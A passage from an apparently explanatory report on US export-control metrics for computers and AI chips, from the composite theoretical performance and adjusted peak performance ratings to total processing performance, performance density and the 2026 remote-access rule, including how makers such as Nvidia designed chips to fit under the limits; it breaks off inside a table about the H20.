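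Sun's Fire T2000 server is a real example of this effect. Its chip had eight cores for whole-number work, but they shared one floating-point unit. After starting a floating-point addition, a core had to wait 26 cycles before starting another, so the eight cores together averaged 8/26 of a result per cycle. At 1.2 gigahertz, this gives 0.00037 teraflops, or 0.00011 WT. A single Opteron core rates fourteen times as high, although the T2000 could run eight whole-number programs at once.

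### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

The control limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT. Officials chose it after considering which machines the Defense and Energy Departments used, which machines the government could realistically control, and what computing power countries in Tier 3 could assemble themselves. Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already among the 500 fastest systems in the world.

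All computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS were also below 0.75 WT, so the change relaxed the controls, much more for ordinary processors than for vector processors. The table shows the largest machine within each limit, assuming shared memory and counting only 64-bit arithmetic.

| Type of processor | Up to 190,000 MTOPS | Up to 0.75 WT |
|---|---|---|
| Opteron cores | 48 | 480 |
| Cray X1E processors | 13 | 46 |

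The bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by about 90%. This meant only six fewer applications over the next six months, because few machines had exceeded the old limit.

The rules also contained many lower limits, for purposes such as sales to sanctioned countries. Officials converted each of these by finding a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculating its APP and rounding up. Two chips with similar CTP ratings can differ greatly in 64-bit speed, which is presumably why the converted limits are not always in the original order. A limit of 28,000 MTOPS for certain foreign-made computers became 0.002 WT, while one of 12,000 MTOPS for sales to Americans in Libya became 0.003 WT.

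The limit for software and technology used to develop computers was 0.04 WT. The bureau justified it with a forecast that a dual-core Itanium running at 4 gigahertz would rate 0.0384 WT by the end of 2007. But according to the bureau's own guide, an Itanium 2 core produces four results per cycle, which would give such a chip only 0.0096 WT. Either the forecast was based on a very different design or someone made a mistake.

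In 2006, the bureau moved the CTP formula from the regulations' chapter on computers to the one on electronics, where some entries for microprocessors and the technology to make them still used it.

Wassenaar members later raised the computer limit in several steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) announced an increase from 29 to 70 WT. Servers with 32 processor sockets had come close to the old limit and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips. Banks, hospitals and genetic researchers were also buying more large database servers. The members expected the new limit to leave room for a few years of growth. The 1998 law still refers to composite theoretical performance, but the Commerce Department applied the law's notice requirement to APP and reported to Congress in January 2023. The increase took effect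 60 days later, on 14 March, and 70 WT appears to remain the limit in 2026.

Processors have improved much faster than the limit has risen. The EPYC 9965 has the highest APP that AMD (2026) publishes for its server chips, at 5.391 WT. This is more than seven times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

| Chip | APP (WT) | Limit (WT) | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-core Opteron, 2006 | 0.00312 | 0.75 | 240 |
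| EPYC 9355, 2026 | 1.592 | 70 | 43 |
| EPYC 9965, 2026 | 5.391 | 70 | 12 |

The limit therefore allows far fewer server chips than it did in 2006. A 32-socket server stays within 70 WT only if each processor is rated at about 2.19 WT or less. Thirteen of the 27 chips in AMD's EPYC 9005 series exceed that figure.

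## How computer makers stayed under the limits before the AI chip rules

A computer could stay under an export limit because its maker had scaled back the design or shipped it with few processors and room for more. A buyer could also buy several small computers, each under the limit, and connect them into a large one. There is little public evidence that manufacturers planned any of this around export rules. For most of the machines below, the evidence shows only that their ratings were under the limit.

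### Reduced models

The clearest case is a minicomputer from Norsk Data, a Norwegian company that introduced its 32-bit ND-500 series in 1981. The *Hardware list* on NDWiki, a site about the company's machines, describes the ND-505/CX as a version "reduced to 29 address bits for COCOM compliance". Another NDWiki page describes what appears to be the same machine but gives the figure as 31 bits. It says Norsk Data cut one pin on the backplane, the board that connects the computer's circuit boards, so that the machine no longer counted as a "superminicomputer". That passage is tagged "citation needed". Both pages say the company altered the machine to satisfy the export rules, but neither identifies the specific rule.

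The limit on processing data rate (PDR) was probably not the reason for the shorter addresses. PDR depends partly on the length of instructions that can reach all of main memory, so shorter addresses can lower it, but only slightly. If the example machine with a PDR of 357 Mbit/s had 29-bit instructions instead of 32-bit ones, its PDR would still be 332 Mbit/s. A limit on installed memory is also an unlikely explanation, because a 29-bit address can reach 512 megabytes, far more than the larger of the two memory limits for China in October 1987, which was about 17 megabytes.

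According to the CIA, reviewers of computer sales to China considered 12 technical parameters besides bus rate and PDR, including graphics display size and disk speed. A maker could therefore have good reason to remove a feature that hardly affected the rating.

Not every deliberately slowed computer was an export model. In the 1980s Digital Equipment wanted to sell a cheaper version of one of its VAX computers without designing a new processor. According to a recollection on a computer history mailing list, *The VAX 8800 was also the advent of the DEC BI bus*, the company's engineers added do-nothing steps to the microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction.

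The same trick would have lowered a PDR, because exporters calculated it from published execution times. To cut the example machine's PDR from 357 to 285, the older of the two China limits that Tech Monitor reported, its maker would have had to make every operation take slightly more than 25% longer. There is no good evidence that Digital or anyone else did this for export.

Evidence from the CTP years is no stronger. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) counted the unlicensed sales to China between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS:

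| Period | Computers |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 23 |
| 1997 | 123 |
| First three quarters of 1998 (planned) | 434 |

About 77% of the high performance computers exported to China, including a few sold under licence, rated below 4,000. This suggests that manufacturers were not designing machines to fit just under the ceiling of 7,000, since many would then have rated close to it. The committee did not count machines rated below 2,000, so the figures can't show whether makers aimed at that limit, which applied to military buyers.

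A rating just under a limit would be weak evidence that a company designed the machine to stay under it, because officials sometimes set the limit to fit the machine, as they did with the 28,000 MTOPS limit in 2000.

### Small configurations with room to grow

Under CTP, exporters rated a computer as configured at shipment. GAO gave the example of a machine with four processor slots that ships with only one filled. If each processor rated 10,000 MTOPS and all four shared memory, the machine would rate 10,000 MTOPS at shipment and 32,500 with every slot filled. In late 2000 the limit for countries such as China was 28,000 MTOPS, so the maker could have exported the one-processor version without a licence.

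GAO did not name a manufacturer that had done this, but large servers were commonly sold in many sizes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide describes two such servers: Hewlett-Packard's HP 9000 Superdome, with 4 to 128 processors, and IBM's p595, with up to 64 processors in assemblies of 16. The table adds approximate CTP ratings, counting only 64-bit arithmetic and treating all the memory as shared.

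| Server | Processors | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP 9000 Superdome | 4 | 13,500 | 0.00528 |
| HP 9000 Superdome | 128 | 423,000 | 0.169 |
| IBM p595 | 16 | 92,000 | 0.0365 |
| IBM p595 | 64 | 365,000 | 0.146 |
| *Limit in early 2006 (CTP) and from April 2006 (APP)* | | *190,000* | *0.75* |

In the last months of CTP, either server could be above or below the limit, depending on how many processors the customer ordered. A buyer could start with a small configuration and add to it later. This does not show that either company designed its server to avoid the limit, since customers everywhere wanted to start small and expand. Under APP, even the largest versions of both servers were far below the limit of 0.75 WT.

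An exporter could not avoid a licence simply by dividing a large computer into two shipments. When the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security evaluated upgrades by the final configuration, according to its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. In the bureau's example, a customer with a 69,000 MTOPS system wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. Each part is below the limit, but the exporter has to state the total of 209,000 in the application and describe the old system, including its processors and their clock speed.

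This did not solve the problem GAO had described, in which the customer fills the empty slots with processors bought separately. Each processor was below the limit, and its seller might not know where it would end up.

Some of the experts GAO consulted suggested rating a computer by the highest performance its user could attain, so that a machine with four slots would always count as having four processors. Buyers could then no longer fill empty slots to exceed the limit unnoticed, but customers who never intended to fill them would face the same licence requirement. Critics also pointed out that buyers could still join several computers together or replace the processors with a later, faster generation, which a rating at the time of sale could not account for.

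### Machines that speed up after a payment

Some manufacturers sell computers with part of their performance locked, then unlock it for an additional fee. Under the 2006 guide, the exporter rates such a computer as shipped and recalculates its APP if its performance later increases. This applies only if nobody except the manufacturer or its authorised agent can unlock the extra performance.

For example, SGI's Altix 3700 had an APP of 0.983 WT with 512 processors. If SGI had installed all 512 but enabled only 384, the machine would have rated 0.737 WT, just below the limit of 0.75 WT. Unlocking the other 128 would have raised the rating to 0.983 WT, and SGI would have had to treat the machine as above the limit.

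Under the as-shipped rule, a buyer does not need a licence for performance it may never use. But all the hardware is already abroad when the rating changes, so the control depends on the manufacturer's lock. The guide also excludes spare processors reserved for breakdowns and any others the programmer cannot use.

### Separate computers joined by the buyer

Clusters were far better documented than export models with reduced performance, and they required no changes by the manufacturer. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) combined the performance of all the processors in a hypercube, but not that of computers on an ordinary network. The earlier metric, processing data rate (PDR), had counted a hypercube's processors separately.

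In the early 1990s IBM advertised that a cluster of its RS/6000 workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Goodman and colleagues, such a cluster consisted of standard workstations, network boards and cables. It could run a separate program on each workstation or divide one program among them using software such as PVM, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed and placed in the public domain. For export, CTP would have been calculated separately for each workstation, however many the customer bought.

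Livermore is an American laboratory and needed no licence, so this was not a case of avoiding export controls. But IBM was openly selling a group of ordinary workstations as a replacement for a supercomputer, and almost 100,000 RS/6000s were already in use worldwide.

Transputers, microprocessors from the British company Inmos, were even easier to combine because each had built-in communication links. A buyer could put up to 32 on a board and connect several boards. A few hundred transputers had a theoretical peak of several hundred megaflops, and the same program could run on one or many without changes. Goodman and colleagues suggested that makers could build boards on which the links stopped before the edge, so that transputers on different boards could not communicate. They did not report that anyone had made such boards for export.

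Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by May 1999, according to Commerce's technical advisers. GAO published photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in India, a Tier 3 country. It also found an Indian computer centre that advertised a system of clustered workstations, although the centre was on the US government's list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes.

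The U.S. House Select Committee reported that China had also assembled several computers of its own from American microprocessors, and that the latest might reach 10,000 MTOPS. That was about as fast as the most powerful computers the United States had exported to China.

A cluster can do less than the combined ratings of its machines suggest. A Livermore analysis cited by GAO estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. However, connecting the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, thought clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Livermore analysis suggested that this extra work would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

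Some programs cannot be divided among separate computers, and some battlefield systems need results faster than a cluster can produce them. A limit on individual machines could still restrict both.

### The cluster rule in adjusted peak performance

When APP replaced CTP in 2006, officials kept the exclusion for computers connected by industry-standard products such as Ethernet, InfiniBand and Myrinet. They rated such a cluster by its fastest single computer. If a manufacturer used its own specially designed network, the exporter had to add up the performance of all the processors.

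In the bureau's example of an ordinary cluster, each node is a server with two dual-core Opteron chips and has a rating of 4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT. A cluster of any number of these nodes on an Ethernet network has the same rating as a single node.

The Cray XT3 used single-core Opterons with the same clock speed and the same number of results per cycle, but Cray connected them with its own network. With 4,096 processors, its rating is 4,096 × 0.00156 = 6.39 WT. An Ethernet cluster of 1,024 servers has the same number of cores and the same theoretical peak, but its rating is 1/1,024 of the Cray's.

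The Cray XT3 would have exceeded the limit of 0.75 WT with 481 processors, while no number of the Opteron servers on Ethernet could exceed it. Cray's faster network justifies some difference in rating, but the two systems would perform similarly on work that needs little communication between processors.

SGI's Altix 4700 had up to 20 nodes of 512 processors each, with SGI's own network inside each node and InfiniBand or Ethernet between nodes. Only one node counted toward the rating, so the full machine with 10,240 processors rated 0.983 WT instead of 19.7 WT. It still exceeded the limit. With 390 processors per node, it would have rated 0.749 WT and stayed under the limit however many nodes the customer bought.

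The 2006 guide explains the exclusion only as a continuation of past practice under CTP. GAO had recorded a more substantial reason in 2000, when it asked about controlling the equipment used to connect computers. Officials from the weapons laboratories and the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments said that fast commercial networking hardware was already cheap and available worldwide. They said controls would work only if all of it came from the United States or from countries that had agreed to enforce American policy. Industry representatives thought some high-end products could still be controlled because they were proprietary and buyers needed the vendor's support.

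Goodman and colleagues had found the same difference in Intel's iPSC/860, a parallel computer introduced in 1990. Most of its parts were commercial products, but Intel made its own chips for passing messages between processors. These would have been the hardest parts for a foreign builder to obtain.

The rule therefore counted the connections that governments had some chance of controlling, but it ranked similar amounts of computing power very differently. McLoughlin and Fergusson, by contrast, included clusters of workstations or personal computers in their definition of high performance computers.

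The rating method also gave manufacturers an incentive to use standard networks. In the guide, a hypothetical IBM system with 672 processors in 48 nodes rates 1.567 WT when IBM's own high-speed switch connects the nodes. With Ethernet, it would rate 0.0365 WT, the same as its fastest node. Nothing in the guide suggests that IBM or SGI chose a network to lower an export rating, and standard networks were attractive anyway because they were inexpensive.

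## Total processing performance and performance density: the AI chip rules since 2022

Adjusted peak performance (APP) rates a cluster on an ordinary network only as highly as its fastest single computer, and it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI developers use clusters of thousands of chips and mostly calculate with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, so APP is a poor measure of a machine's usefulness for AI. In October 2022 the United States added a separate metric for AI chips and left APP in place for computers.

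### Why officials rated chips and short numbers

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal values, called weights, which requires repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The weights do not need the sixteen decimal digits of a 64-bit number. Shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, so designers can fit many more arithmetic units on a chip.

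The Bureau of Industry and Security had left short numbers out of APP because they inflated the ratings of mass-market machines under the older metric, composite theoretical performance (CTP). But by 2022, officials wanted to control short-number arithmetic. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using AI and supercomputers for military planning, radar, signals intelligence, weapons design and the surveillance of its citizens.

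Rating the chip also avoids the old question of what counts as one computer. Buyers connect AI servers by the hundred or the thousand, but a chip keeps the same rating wherever it is installed. Under the 2022 rule, a computer was controlled if any single chip inside it reached the limit, so a server with eight such chips had the same status as a server with one.

A computer can exceed the APP limit and also contain a controlled chip. One commenter complained that exporters had no guidance on which limit applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the chip metric describes one chip, while APP describes the combined performance of many. It added a line to the APP entry to address computers that also meet the chip limits.

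### The two-part test of October 2022

A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Performance:** its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer rate:** it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, adding up both directions and all connections. Traffic to and from ordinary working memory did not count.

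A chip could reach a total processing performance of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If it supported several bit lengths, the exporter used the one that gave the highest result.

The transfer rate matters because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Developers divide the work among many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results and are idle while they wait for data over slow connections. A chip met the transfer-rate condition if the buyer could program it to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a maker could not avoid it with a software setting that the buyer could reverse. The test required both conditions, so a chip with a transfer rate of 590 gigabytes per second needed no licence under it, however fast the chip calculated.

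Exporters soon found that they could calculate the performance figure in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security had defined the bit length as that of the longest input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. A chip that performs 200 trillion such operations per second would rate 3,200 at 16 bits, which is below the limit, and 6,400 at 32 bits, which is above it.

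The word "operation" also caused difficulty. For arithmetic units that do not execute ordinary program instructions, exporters had to count 2N − 1 operations for each result based on N inputs. On a literal reading, a unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third has three inputs and performs five operations, whereas data sheets list two. One commenter asked whether the phrase "bit-manipulation operations" covered any kind of data processing, including processing by chips in network routers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment.

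### Supercomputers defined by volume

The 2022 rule also brought back the word "supercomputer", which the Clinton administration had removed from the regulations in 1996. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less.

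The volume corresponds to 400 equipment racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. It may include the empty floor between racks and extend over adjacent storeys of a building. The volume limit is presumably meant to exclude computers scattered over many sites, whose nominal speeds would total 100 petaflops although they could not work closely together. The limit is easier to apply than APP's test of the network because an inspector can measure a room.

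The volume is more than large enough for a modern AI cluster to reach 100 petaflops. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has a 64-bit peak of about 67 teraflops, so about 1,500 of them would be enough. At 32 chips per rack, they would fill 47 racks.

This definition determines when an end-use control applies. An exporter who knows that a listed part will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence even if the part's own rating is low. The usual exceptions, such as the one for replacement parts, do not apply.

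### Total processing performance

Officials considered writing a practical guide to the chip metric, as they had for APP, but decided to simplify the text instead. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old wording with total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The bit length is the length of the longer number being multiplied, so the length of the running total no longer matters. The exporter adds up the ratings of all the processing units on a chip and uses the highest TPP if the chip supports several bit lengths.

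The formula contains a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheet speeds in teraflops or TOPS (trillions of operations per second) already include this doubling, so an exporter using them multiplies only by the bit length.

Exporters must also use the rate for dense matrices. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, which gives a higher "sparse" rate that manufacturers often advertise. Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100 gives 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The dense rate is half of that, about 989 teraflops.

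- The H100 performs 989 ÷ 2 = 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second.
- Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.
- Starting from the dense data sheet rate gives the same answer, 989 × 16 = 15,824.

An exporter who doubled the 989, or who used the sparse rate, would get about 31,600. Making both mistakes would give about 63,300.

The table compares the H100's ratings for different types of arithmetic.

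| Arithmetic | Dense peak (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit results are the same apart from rounding, because the H100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The chip would fall below 4,800 if only its 64-bit arithmetic counted.

A 16-bit operation counts for a quarter as much as a 64-bit operation under TPP, compared with half under CTP. A unit that performs either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time therefore has the same TPP at either length. The H100 has a high TPP because it performs nearly fifteen times as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers, far more than the fourfold difference in length would explain.

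### Performance density and the area that counts

Performance density (PD) is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may contain several. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the silicon surface. Chipmakers generally use these transistors in manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres and below.

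The H100 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres, so its PD is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

The performance density calculation includes only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors. The whole area of such a die counts, including its caches, but separate memory stacks do not, even when they share a package with the logic die. Officials clarified both points at a briefing in November 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

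A package with a TPP of 3,000 might contain 600 square millimetres of advanced logic and a 400 square millimetre die with flat transistors that handles connections. Its PD is 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5.0, because the area of the die with flat transistors is excluded. If both dies counted, the PD would be 3.0. Without this exclusion, makers could lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package. Taken literally, the definition gives no PD for a chip made entirely with flat transistors, since its applicable area is zero.

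Performance density (PD) roughly measures how advanced a chip is, because newer designs and manufacturing processes deliver more operations from the same area. But calculating it requires the chip's die area, which manufacturers do not always publish. CSET examined more than 100 chips and could not calculate PD for some of them because it could not find their die area.

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, cannot calculate TPP and PD from a customer's design files, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. In 2023 officials therefore gave them a cruder warning sign. A foundry must investigate further if a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Even accurate calculations can give different results at different stages of production, because makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging.

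### From transfer rate to density

The 2023 rule removed the transfer-rate test after a year, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was restricted whatever its transfer rate. Chip designers, including Nvidia, had legally made versions of their chips for China with connections slower than 600 gigabytes per second, and officials concluded that these could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips.

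In answer to a comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was retaining the transfer rate in the revised entry, but the legal text of that entry does not contain it. The National Law Review described the transfer rate as removed. A transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second remained in a separate entry for less powerful chips, which need a licence for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

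Removing the transfer rate still left buyers able to use many chips rated below 4,800 in place of a few rated above it. Simply lowering the limit to 1,600 would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data centre chips that, according to CSET, the government did not want to control. Officials added performance density to separate new, efficient chips from old ones with the same TPP.

Dividing a chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each but leaves the performance density (PD) unchanged. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956 and an area of 203.5 square millimetres. Each chip's TPP would be below 4,800, but its PD would still be 19.4.

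The October 2023 tests are as follows for exports to China.

| Designed or marketed for data centres? | TPP | PD | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| Yes | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| Yes | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Yes | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| No | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |
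| No | Below 4,800 | Any | None under these tests |

Where rows overlap, the stricter requirement applies. "Advance notice" means the exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to review the shipment with other agencies and can refuse it. CSET calls this an expedited licence.

The density limit of 5.92 looks less arbitrary when compared with the older TPP limit of 4,800. A chip exactly at both limits would have an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the maximum of about 858 that standard chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. The density limit therefore covers smaller chips that deliver at least as much performance per square millimetre as a very large chip at the old limit.

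A data centre chip can avoid both requirements if its density is low enough for its TPP:

| TPP just below | PD must be below | Area must exceed (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | No limit | No minimum |
| 2,400 | 3.2 | 750 |
| 4,800 | 1.6 | 3,000 |

A single die can have an area of 750 square millimetres, but not 3,000. For a chip with a single advanced die, the practical limit for unrestricted sale to China was therefore a TPP just below 2,400. A chip at that limit needs nearly as much silicon as an H100 but has less than a sixth of its performance.

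Buyers can still avoid the controls by splitting performance among chips that each have a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a tenth of the H100's performance would each have a TPP of 1,582, and none would need a licence if they were on separate circuit boards. According to CSET, exporters calculate TPP and PD at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board, so ten of these chips on one board would have a combined TPP of 15,824. With separate boards, the buyer would have to connect ten times as many parts, which makes training slower and more expensive.

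### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

Gaming chips and AI chips do much the same arithmetic, so regulators cannot tell them apart by TPP. As gaming chips improve, more of them will pass any fixed limit. To keep the lower limits from gradually covering consumer products, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

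Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres, which gives a PD of 10. The maker needs a licence to export it to China if it sells the chip for data centres, but under these tests it doesn't need a licence or have to give advance notice if it designs and sells the chip only for games. CSET expected officials and lawyers to look for data centre features, such as a socket for high-speed connections, and to read press releases and data sheets.

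Under the earlier metrics, anyone with a machine's specifications could in principle calculate whether it was above the limit. With this criterion, the tests for AI chips also depend on the maker's intentions, or at least on its advertising. Gaming chips installed in a data centre can do the same calculations as data-centre chips, although they may lack the connections needed to work well in large numbers.

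### Memory bandwidth

Like CTP and APP, TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory. When an AI model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, often doing only a little arithmetic with each. Its arithmetic units then spend much of their time waiting for data, so a chip with a lower TPP but faster memory can produce text more quickly.

In December 2024 officials began to control the memory itself, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. The rule rates it by memory bandwidth density:

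**Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory package or stack in square millimetres**

The control limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3, well above the limit. The control applies to memory sold separately. When the memory is already packaged with a processor, the processor's TPP and PD normally determine the whole package's control status.

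In January 2026, memory speed became part of the policy on processors too. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell controlled data centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the usual type of working memory, and according to JD Supra, the total covers all the traffic between the chip and its DRAM.

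Neither figure is a density, so chip size does not matter under this policy. The table gives approximate ratings based on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| *Case-by-case review below* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so only the memory figure shows that the H200 is better for many uses. Officials evidently chose the limits to fit existing products. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X, and the MI325X's TPP is less than 1% below the limit.

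The change gave licence applications a better chance but did not raise the limit at which a chip needs a licence, which for data centre chips was still a TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the change covered shipments from the United States, while chips coming from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. For the sales it covered, the Bureau of Industry and Security no longer accepted a data sheet alone and also required an independent American laboratory to test the product to verify its performance and security.

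The official argument for the change was commercial as well as strategic. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. That may be right, but it is a separate matter from the chip's usefulness for training AI models, which the new policy did not change.

### Adding up whole data centres

Limits on each chip don't restrict how many chips a customer can use. The Bureau of Industry and Security first tried to control the total with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was meant to regulate the spread of large clusters of AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but as of August 2026 the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still required licence applicants to state an aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip. They also still mentioned allocations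 of TPP to individual countries.

On 19 November 2026, a new rule applied such a total to remote access, which lets a company rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as treating remote access more like physical shipments.

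According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies with a parent in one of these countries also count. A licence is also needed if a data centre begins to provide that much access after the chips have arrived. Data centres already above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence.

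A TPP of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The limit applies to the computing power available to these customers, not to the size of the data centre. If an operator has 10,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 158 million, and rents 500 of them to Chinese companies, those 500 add up to 7.9 million, which is within the limit.

If the operator rents them another 500 at a second site, the total depends on whether the two sites are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities with networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence; otherwise, each site counts separately at 7.9 million.

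The 2026 rule reverses the aggregation rule of CTP and APP, which excluded ordinary networks. It can count chips in different buildings toward the same total, and it does not reduce that total for the time chips spend waiting for one another.

Aggregate TPP also does not measure how long a customer uses the chips. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million whether a company rents them for a week or a year, although they can do 52 times as much work in a year. If the work divides equally well among the chips, a customer with 700 H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of just under 11.1 million, could do in ten weeks what a customer with 1,000 does in seven.

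## How AI chips have been designed to the limits

The evidence that companies design products around export limits is much stronger for AI chips than for earlier computers. CSET lists six models that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, created for China under the 2022 and 2023 rules: the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D. Intel did the same with three products. The companies mostly took an existing chip and disabled some of its connections or computing cores, depending on which term of the rule they had to satisfy.

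### Slower connections: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and its transfer rate at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lowered only the transfer rate. The ratings below are calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
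| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but the chip needed no licence. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes both Chinese versions as basically identical to the originals apart from slower connections and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. The slower arithmetic made no difference to the two-part test, but it may have been related to the separate rule on supercomputers, which counted 64-bit speed.

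How much a slow connection between chips slows training depends on the program. Suppose that in each step of training a chip calculates for 20 milliseconds and exchanges 3.6 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 4 milliseconds on an H100 and 9 on an H800. If the chip calculates first and exchanges afterwards, a step takes 24 milliseconds on the H100 and 29 on the H800, or 21% longer. If the programmers overlap the exchange with the calculation, a step takes 20 milliseconds on both chips.

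The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute part of its success to programming of this kind, which made up for the slow connections. The October 2023 rule had already dropped the transfer rate as a criterion and restricted both chips by the time those models became famous.

### Less arithmetic, plenty of memory: the H20

The 2023 rule limited both TPP and performance density (PD). Nvidia responded mainly with the H20, which uses the H100's silicon with most of the matrix arithmetic disabled. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The chip's area is still 814 square millimetres, which gives a PD of 2.91.

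| Test for a data centre chip | TPP of 2,368 | PD of 2.91 | Requirement applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: TPP of 4,800 or more | Too low | Irrelevant | No |
| Licence: TPP of 1,600 or more, PD of 5.92 or more | High enough | Too low | No |
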